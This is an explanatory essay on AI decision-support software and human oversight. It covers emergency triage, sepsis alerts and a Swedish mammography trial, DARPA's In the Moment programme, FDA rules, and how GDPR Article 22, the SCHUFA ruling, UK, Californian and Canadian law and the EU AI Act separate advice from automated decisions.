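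Faster software can leave more time for checking. If a program finds in a minute what used to take an analyst a morning, she could spend the rest of the morning trying to prove it wrong. Two hundred reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 1,600 hours a day, enough for four hours on each of 400 targets or 19 minutes on each of 5,000. In the war with Iran, commanders seem to have used much of the time saved to attack more targets. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the order for an overwhelming first assault left staff less time to finalise the targets, even with Maven's help.

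## What do they do in medicine?

Unlike armies, hospitals can test decision support by choosing at random which patients get care with the software, then measuring deaths, waiting times and missed cancers. The results vary a lot by task. Some of the best come from a Swedish trial of breast screening, where most of the labour the software saved came from a step that no doctor accepts or rejects.

### Emergency triage

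Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In most American emergency departments, a nurse gives each new arrival a level from 1, for someone who may die without immediate treatment, to 5, for someone who may need only a prescription. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go ahead of everyone else. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track, where staff can treat them without a bed. Patients at level 3 tend to wait longest.

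*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that proposes this level in three emergency departments of one American health system. It uses what the nurse already records: age, sex, how the patient arrived, five vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From these it estimates the risk that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, the risk that the patient will need emergency surgery, and the chance that the hospital will admit the patient. If either of the first two risks passes a threshold, the program proposes level 1 or 2. Otherwise the chance of admission determines whether it proposes 3, 4 or 5. The proposal appears within seconds, with reasons in ordinary language, and the nurse can enter any level.

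Suppose a man of 67 walks in complaining of indigestion. His pulse is 96 and his other readings are close to normal. The program puts his risk of needing intensive care at 2 per cent and his chance of admission at 30 per cent, and proposes level 3. The nurse notices that he is grey and sweating, but the program has no field for either sign. She suspects a heart attack and enters level 2 instead, so he gets a heart tracing within minutes. A busier nurse might have accepted level 3.

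After the three departments introduced the program, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 per cent, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8 to 39.7 per cent. By subtraction, the combined share at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3 to 24.9 per cent. The median visit fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the software. The departments also handled 7,795 more visits in the same number of days, without extra staff or space. As in the war with Iran, much of the time saved was used to do more, though here that meant treating people who might otherwise have gone without care.

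These figures compare the 180 days before the change with the 180 days after it, with no control department. At the first site, the earlier period began in November 2020, during the pandemic. Some of the researchers also work for Danaher, the parent company of the tool's maker. More importantly, shorter visits are weak evidence of safety. The program mostly moved patients to less urgent levels, so its most dangerous mistake would be sending a seriously ill patient to the fast track, and such mistakes are too rare to affect the median visit length.

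At seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, researchers compared a model's predictions of which patients would need admission with those of more than 500 triage nurses, over nearly 50,000 visits. Combining the two was not significantly more accurate than using the model alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. But admission is only a rough substitute for urgency. The case for letting nurses overrule the program depends on the few patients whose grey skin matters more than their pulse, and those patients hardly affect an average over so many visits.

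### A proposed level and a reordered queue

A triage program could also reorder the waiting list without proposing the change first. Suppose a doctor sees a new patient every ten minutes, and the program moves a woman from tenth place to second. She waits 80 minutes less, and each of the eight people she overtakes waits ten minutes more. If the program has placed her too high, those eight people wait longer because of an error that nobody has reviewed. If the program had only proposed a higher triage level for her, the nurse could have rejected it after a moment's attention.

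Wrongly moving a patient down the list is worse, because no message draws attention to it. A man who drops from third place to twelfth waits an extra hour and a half, and the nurse sees only a list with his name at the bottom.

Such a program can fairly be called decision support if the nurse reads the whole list each time and knows why each person is where he is. If she calls whoever is at the top, as most people would with a list supposedly sorted by urgency, the program has decided who goes next, even though she could have called anyone. It then works at level 7 or 8 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer acts first and a person may find out afterwards. A hospital could turn it back into advice by showing each proposed move beside the old position and changing the order only when the nurse agrees.

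Radiology departments use AI decision-support software. Several products examine head scans for signs of bleeding and move suspicious ones up the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still makes every diagnosis, but the software has changed how long each patient waits for it.

### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Nurses use a triage tool once per patient, when they are already looking at that patient. An alert program runs all the time and interrupts people who are doing something else, so its false alarms are more disruptive. The best-known figures come from a 2021 University of Michigan test of a sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, about 7 per cent of them with sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of the stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the alerts were right, so a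 doctor who responded to every one would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Epic has since reworked the model, so these figures apply to the old version.

A sepsis alert helps only if somebody acts on it. A different system, TREWS, developed by Johns Hopkins University, asks the doctor to confirm or dismiss each alert. In a 2022 study at five hospitals, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a doctor had confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. That is encouraging, but doctors weren't randomly assigned to respond quickly, and they may have been quicker with clearer cases or on quieter wards.

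A trial published in 2025 provides stronger evidence. It tested CONCERN, an early-warning system from Columbia University. Nurses tend to check on patients more often and write more notes when they are worried about them, and CONCERN uses these patterns in their records to estimate the risk of deterioration. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to see its scores or carry on as usual. Over about 61,000 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given moment was 36 per cent lower in the units with the scores, and stays were 11 per cent shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter, probably because staff moved patients sooner.

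CONCERN may have succeeded partly because its information comes from the bedside nurse, who has already formed a judgement. The score mostly passes that judgement on to a doctor who might not have heard about it, rather than replacing it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Almost all the mammograms that radiologists read in breast-screening programmes show nothing wrong. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one independently, but *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether using software could safely eliminate most of the second readings.

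Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national programme to have their mammograms read by standard double reading or with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists to consider.

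About 90 per cent of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45 per cent, close to the 44 per cent measured in the trial. Yet screening detected more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the comparison group.

More detection isn't necessarily better, since some small tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*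 presents this as 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. The count is accurate, but a difference of eleven could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show only that AI reading was not much worse, which they defined in advance as a rate no more than 20 per cent higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so even the upper end of the interval was just within that limit.

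| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivity comes from the first two rows, since 6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55 is about 80.5 per cent. It therefore rises with every extra cancer found, even one that would never have caused trouble. AI reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have shown up within two years. Radiologists might have found them at the next round, or they might never have caused trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation because most were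 small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is probably true of many of them, but only longer follow-up could show how many.

Results from routine use are similar. In the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, while the false-positive rate fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. Neither study assigned women at random.

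The MASAI software marked spots on scans, which was decision support because a radiologist could dismiss a mark. It also decided which scans only one radiologist would read, which was not decision support because nobody approved the decision before it took effect. A second radiologist could have rejected the first one's opinion, and the software removed that check for nine women in ten. The trial suggests that this was a good trade, at least when the remaining radiologist had the marks to help. So the people who run a screening programme can have good reason to let software make some decisions without approval, provided that they have measured what happens to the patients.

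### Advice on treatment

A simple treatment program may list the drugs a guideline allows, while a more advanced one picks the drug or calculates the dose, as insulin calculators do.

Among the best evidence is a set of American trials called INSPIRE, which dealt with antibiotics. Doctors often choose a broad-spectrum drug in case the patient has resistant bacteria, and overuse of such drugs breeds more resistance. When a doctor in the trial ordered one, a program estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection from the records. If the risk was below 10 per cent, a message recommended a narrower drug, which the doctor could accept or decline. In 59 hospitals, this cut the use of broad-spectrum drugs for pneumonia by 28 per cent compared with ordinary efforts to discourage them, and the patients did no worse. The hospitals with the prompt also gave doctors training and feedback, so the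 message can't take all the credit. (The program used a statistical model that not everyone would call AI.)

In INSPIRE, the doctor chose first and the software flagged the choice afterwards. The German screening system similarly shows a warning when a radiologist marks a scan as normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious. This order has an advantage over the usual one because doctors have to form their own view before they see the software's output. It doesn't work for alerts, which are meant to reach someone who isn't yet thinking about the patient.

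### In the Moment

Army medics also triage, often with too few people and supplies for the number of wounded, and they can disagree about whom to treat first. One medic may give the only helicopter seat to the most badly hurt soldier, and another may give it to the one most likely to survive. In 2022 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called In the Moment to build algorithms for such decisions. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, said in the announcement that the usual ways of evaluating AI would not work here because they require people to agree on the right outcome (DARPA, 2022).

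Since nobody could score the algorithms against correct answers, the programme compared them with people. One group of contractors worked out how to measure the attributes that shape a trusted expert's choices. DARPA assigned Kitware and Parallax to build algorithms with matching attributes, and CACI to evaluate them (DARPA, 2023). *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes an alignment score between the human and the algorithm, and a test of whether a higher score makes people more willing to delegate decisions to the algorithm.

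Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* claims that the first phase succeeded and that closer alignment increased both trust and willingness to delegate in medical triage. Kitware is a contractor that built some of the algorithms, so it is judging its own work. The research used simulated casualties, and willingness to delegate doesn't show that the decisions were good. A medic may well trust an algorithm that is aligned with her priorities, but it will also tend to have her blind spots, and she is unlikely to reject advice that matches what she would have done anyway.

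The programme's final aim was to delegate decisions rather than support them. Its second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, is meant to enable what Kitware calls "human-off-the-loop delegation". An algorithm of this kind could also advise a medic, which would be useful for some purposes. But the programme has tested whether people will give up the decision, which doesn't show whether they decide better with advice.

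### The four conditions in American law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software for diagnosis or treatment can count as one. In December 2016, Congress exempted some decision support by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not itself binding, sets out the four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the definition of a device:

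1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from something like a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

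The fourth condition matters most here because it makes the power to reject a legal test. Congress was willing to let a product skip the regulator's checks if a professional could do her own. The FDA recommends that the maker tell her in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how the developers built and tested it, and on which patients. It also recommends that the output show details specific to the patient, including any missing data.

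The table applies the conditions to two products. The first is one of the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure. The second is the hypothetical sepsis program described earlier, which reads a patient's vital signs every few minutes and recommends an antibiotic.

| Condition | Kidney-failure program | Sepsis program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met: it uses the diagnosis, single test results and the patient's details | Not met: repeated readings form a pattern |
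| 2. Medical information | Met | Not met, for the same reason |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met: the doctor gets a list of options | Not met: it gives a specific diagnosis in an urgent case |
| 4. Basis open to review | Met: it names the guidelines and shows how the patient fits them | Not met: the doctor has too little time |
| Result | Not a device | A device |

The sepsis program would be a device even if it used only single readings, because the FDA lists alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis and stroke among products that fail the third or fourth condition. An insulin calculator for patients is also a device, partly because its users are not health professionals.

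The exemption doesn't depend on accuracy. The kidney program could rank its options badly and still qualify, as long as the doctor has the information she needs to notice. The conditions also concern what the maker intends, so an exempt program doesn't become a device if a busy doctor never opens the explanation.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The statute does not mention urgency or explicitly state how many options a program must offer. The FDA added both criteria in its 2022 guidance, as part of its reading of the third condition. Software failed this condition if it supported time-critical decisions or gave a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). A program could therefore be exempt if it listed several antibiotics, but not if it recommended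 only one.

FDA officials gave automation bias as the reason in a webinar that October (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2022). They said a doctor is more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, and has less chance to consider it in an emergency. The shorthand definition of decision support is a program that proposes one solution for a person to accept or reject, but the FDA did not trust people to reject such a solution reliably.

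Critics thought the agency had exceeded its powers. The lawyer Brad Thompson objected that the urgency test was not in the statute (BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*). The rule on single outputs also caused a practical problem when only one drug suited a patient, because a developer could comply only by adding unsuitable ones. The rule allowed ranked lists, but these can steer a hurried doctor towards the first entry almost as strongly as a single recommendation.

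The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under it, a specific output still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The leniency is also less secure than an exemption because, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, the FDA can withdraw it for a product or a whole category.

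The revision changed the reasoning about urgent decisions more than the result. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that time pressure no longer counts under the third condition but still counts under the fourth, because a professional in a hurry can't review the basis of a recommendation. In their examples, a program can escape enforcement if it predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not if it predicts the same trouble within 24 hours. Likewise, a program that gives advice on chronic back pain can escape enforcement, but not one that gives advice on a back injury from an accident.

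Moving the test was an improvement, because a lack of time can stop someone from checking advice. But the FDA has not said how much time is enough. Levin and colleagues' triage program shows a nurse the reasons for its recommendation and lets her choose any level, but she uses it to decide which patients can't wait. Under the FDA's approach, it looks more like the sepsis alert than the kidney program.

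### The European rule

The European Union instead classifies software by how much harm the decisions it informs could cause. Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III, with pacemakers and artificial heart valves, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent body has to assess the product or its maker before sale.

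The rule does not exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can check. The kidney-failure program would be a device in Europe, probably above the lowest risk class. Even software that warns of drug interactions, which the FDA lists as exempt, can count as a device. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice decided under the previous law that prescribing software is a device if it checks a patient's data for interactions and excessive doses.

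Each approach has a weakness. The American exemption assumes that professionals will use the explanations they get, while the European rule can require an outside assessment of a program that does little more than look up a guideline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including its rule on software. If the aim is to protect patients from advice that nobody checks, Europe's starting point seems safer, because it is easier to estimate in advance the harm from a wrong decision than how carefully a doctor will check the advice.

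### Can a clinician review the basis of a neural network's output?

A neural network computes its output using thousands or millions of numerical settings, none of which means anything to a doctor by itself. Whether such a program can ever meet the fourth condition depends on what "basis" means.

The FDA's guidance allows decision-support software to use machine learning. The FDA asks for a summary of the software's method, and its examples of methods include AI and machine learning. One program in the guidance, which learned from 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, fails because its maker did not properly disclose its inputs, say whether the test data were independent of the training data, or identify the variables that most influenced each recommendation. A maker could supply all three pieces of information for a machine-learning program. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose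 mechanism nobody fully understands, relying on trials to show that the drugs work.

Levin and colleagues' triage tool explains its prediction for a single patient using Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the average patient has a 25 per cent chance of admission and the model predicts 61 per cent for this one. Low oxygen might add 17 percentage points, age 14 and arrival by ambulance 9, while a normal temperature subtracts 4 (25 + 17 + 14 + 9 − 4 = 61). Each contribution is the average change in the prediction when that fact is added, taken over every possible order of adding the facts. A nurse who sees that oxygen contributed most can measure it again, in case the patient's finger was too cold for the sensor.

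The opposite answer is that she has reviewed the inputs but not the reasoning. She can see from the figures that ambulance arrival raised the score, but not whether it should have. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals gave them more intensive care, but a doctor who sent them home on the model's advice could have killed them. A neural network was the most accurate of the models, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because they couldn't tell whether it had learned other misleading patterns like this one.

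Explanations of outputs based on images are also incomplete. Software can colour the part of an X-ray that most affected its output, but Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that this shows only where the important region is, so the doctor has to guess what in it mattered. People tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues trust thorough testing more than explanations of individual outputs.

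The sceptics are right about the reasoning, but a doctor can sometimes reject advice well without knowing the reasoning. When the software in the Swedish trial marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can examine the spot herself and decide whether it looks like cancer. A forecast that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of sepsis gives a doctor nothing comparable to examine, so she depends much more on the explanation. American law ignores this difference. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software in the Swedish trial as a neural network called Transpara. It fails the first condition because it analyses images, however easily a radiologist can check its marks. A program that predicts long-term heart risk from a few test results can escape enforcement, although the doctor may not learn for years whether the prediction was right.

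## How do privacy and AI laws separate advice from automated decisions?

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan after a program gives her a low score. Her rights often depend on who made the decision. If the program made it, privacy law in most of Europe gives her the right to have a person review her case and to learn how the program reached the score. She may have little more than the ordinary right to see the data the bank holds about her if a loan officer made the decision after seeing the score.

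The bank therefore has less compliance work if it can call the score advice. In a National Law Review note on California's privacy rules, a law firm tells businesses that they can avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if people are involved enough in their decisions. This incentive can benefit applicants if the bank pays trained officers to check every score. But the bank could try to get the same legal benefit more cheaply through nominal approval, by employing people who lack the time or authority to reject a score.

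The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

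The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main privacy law since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

EU courts treat the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give her side, contest the outcome and have a human intervene. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

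All of this depends on the word "solely". In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, which would let a company escape the ban by having an employee glance at each result. They want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Even this stricter reading leaves a difficulty when one company produces the score and another makes the decision.

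### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German agency that scores people for lenders. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It presented its score as decision support, saying that it only informed its clients and that they made the decisions.

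The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is, where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refuse loans "in almost all cases" when a score is too low.

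The judges were worried about a gap in protection that could leave an applicant unable to get an explanation from anyone. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank might have to explain it, but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The SCHUFA ruling conflicts with the usual understanding of decision support, in which an output has no effect until a person acts on it. Under the ruling, a credit score can be a decision even though a loan officer still has to sign the refusal. That seems right from the applicant's side, but it makes the score's status depend on how closely the bank follows it. An agency could sell identical scores to two banks and have them count as decisions at only one, and it couldn't tell which from its own software.

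It is also unclear how far the ruling extends. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took the phrase "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court's description of lending. The CJEU did not say what share of cases would be enough. Its reasoning about the gap also concerned three parties. A bank that calculates its own scores can explain them itself, so the question there is probably again whether the loan officer's review is genuine.

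After the ruling, an agency may still produce credit scores under one of the three exceptions, although the Wiesbaden court doubted that German law was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people may demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

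In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. So the original Article 22 still applied in late 2026.

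### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

This definition writes into statute roughly what the European authorities had said in guidelines, but the consequences are milder. British organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them, let them respond and contest the result, and involve a human on request. The main remaining restriction is on the use of sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A bank that wrongly calls its loan decisions advisory may therefore have broken a ban if it is in the EU, while in Britain its breach is the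 failure to provide the required safeguards.

The act says little about what makes involvement meaningful. It requires anyone judging the matter to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and it lets a minister add further rules. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is more specific. The reviewer should:

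- look at the decision while it can still change,
- have the discretion and authority to alter it,
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks,
- take into account the data behind the decision.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person. Checking an occasional sample isn't enough, because nobody has looked at the rest, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement. In one ICO example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee's late arrivals and a manager issues a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful because they reviewed the data before deciding.

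These criteria cover most of the reasons a person's approval can be nominal, such as a lack of information, skill or authority, but they don't include a minimum time per case. The ICO does ask organisations to record how the person was involved, and those records could show that a reviewer approved 200 refusals in an hour.

The guidance was still a draft when consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO, which was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September, promised a final version that summer. It is also preparing a statutory code, which is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

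Section 80 sets a different test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This wording is very close to the common shorthand for decision support, and it shows how little that shorthand requires, since an opportunity is enough even if nobody uses it. If a program acts unless an officer stops it within ten minutes, its decisions would presumably not count as automated, although it works in veto mode. The police must meet the stricter standard of meaningful involvement, with some exceptions that allow a human to reconsider the decision afterwards.

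### "Substantially replace" in California

The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates automated decision-making technology, which it defines as tools that use personal data to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology*, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

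If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the system falls completely outside the rules however much weight its output carried, so "substantially" is not a matter of degree in this definition. Earlier drafts were broader. In 2023 the agency proposed to cover any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". The next version, described in the National Law Review's *California's privacy regulator had busy November*, covered systems whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. That resembled the SCHUFA test, since a lender that draws strongly on a score presumably treats it as a key factor. The agency dropped the "key factor" wording in 2025, when it narrowed the rules more generally.

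The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or loans, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then tell people before using it, explain on request how they used it, and usually let people opt out. In some cases, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision.

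### Canada's rules for assisted decisions

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, by contrast, covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any "assessment, recommendation, score, summary or other information" that a system presents to an officer during the decision. A department therefore has to assess such a system's impact, be open about it, check its quality and offer people recourse, even if it calls the system advisory.

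Human involvement comes later, as one of the requirements. Departments rate each system's impact at one of four levels, and a human must make the final decision at the top two. The word "summary" in the guide is also useful because it covers a language model that condenses an immigration file without recommending anything.

However, the directive is a government policy that binds federal departments, so it doesn't cover a private bank. It applies only to systems developed after 1 April 2020 that are in actual use for administrative decisions.

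### One loan score under four laws

Suppose two lenders buy the same score from a credit agency. The score comes with a recommendation to approve or refuse, and officers at both lenders follow it in 97 of 100 cases.

At the careful lender, an officer spends twenty minutes on the applicant's accounts, knows what the score leaves out, and can overrule it. She usually agrees with the score because it is usually right. At the hurried lender, an officer has thirty seconds, sees only the score, and needs a manager's permission to overrule it.

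| Law | Careful lender | Hurried lender | What follows if the law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Uncertain: the agency's score may still be a decision | Automated | A ban, unless a contract, a law or consent permits it; rights to an explanation and usually to a human |
| UK: 2025 act | Not automated | Automated | Permission with safeguards, including a right to contest |
| California: 2026 rules | Not covered | Covered | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal |
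| Canada: federal directive | Covered only if the lender is a federal department | The same | Impact assessment, openness, quality checks and recourse |

(The California row shows how the test itself would apply. In practice a federal financial privacy law takes most consumer loan data outside California's rules.)

The laws produce mostly the same result for the hurried lender. Its officer fails the ICO's criteria because she has neither the information nor the authority to make her own decision, and she fails California's conditions for the same reasons. Only Canada's directive treats the two lenders alike, because it covers assistance of any quality.

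These tests treat the careful lender differently. The British and Californian tests depend on how the officer works, so her twenty minutes settle the question. The SCHUFA test depends on how the score affects the applicant, and it can be hard to tell whether officers independently agree with an accurate score or simply obey it. The lender could argue that its officers don't draw strongly on the score, since they would have reached nearly the same decisions without it. To prove this, it would need a sample of cases that officers judged before seeing the score.

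The 97 per cent agreement rate doesn't settle the EU question either, because the CJEU referred only to what happens after a low score. The program could, for example, recommend refusing 20 of the 100 applicants. If the officers' three disagreements are all approvals of people with low scores, 17 of the 20 are refused, or 85 per cent, which may not be "almost all". If the three disagreements are instead refusals of people the program recommended approving, all 20 people with low scores are refused.

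The EU approach has a clear advantage for an applicant with a wrong entry in her credit file. Even a careful officer can't see how the agency calculated the score, and may give the false entry some weight. If the score counts as a decision, the applicant can ask the agency itself how it was calculated. The British approach is easier for a lender to follow, because a lender can train its officers and give them time, but can't control how often a good officer will agree with a good score.

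### The EU AI Act and the power to override

The EU's AI Act of 2024 avoids much of this difficulty by regulating systems according to their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness, filtering job applications, marking exams and assessing claims for welfare benefits. The loan score is therefore high-risk at both lenders, and its maker has to manage risks, check the training data and keep technical records. The act also requires organisations to tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. People significantly affected by such a decision can usually demand an explanation of the system's role, and both rights apply even when a human is involved in the decision.

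Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome. The exempt work includes:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type,
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter,
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a human assessment,
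- a task that only prepares for an assessment, such as translating a file.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the loan score doesn't qualify. The maker judges whether its own product is exempt but must document its reasons.

The exemption for preparatory tasks looks the weakest, because a translation or file search that omits something can decide the outcome of a case. Article 6(3) still requires that the system pose no significant risk, but the maker judges this before anyone has used the product, and an omission is the kind of risk the maker is most likely to overlook.

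Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular case to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Organisations that use the systems must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under most privacy laws, having a person who can reject the output may free a company from its duties, whereas the AI Act makes providing for such a person a duty. The act doesn't require the overseer to reject anything, and its requirements don't show whether oversight catches errors in practice.

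The AI Act also uses the word "solely" in one of its bans. It prohibits using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A police force that wants to keep a crime-prediction tool therefore has the same reason as a bank to present it as decision support.

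Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use software to rank targets without meeting any of the requirements that a bank must meet when it uses software to rank borrowers. The legal reason for the exclusion is that the EU has limited powers over defence, but the exclusion leaves the most dangerous form of decision support outside the EU's most detailed rules on people's ability to override software.

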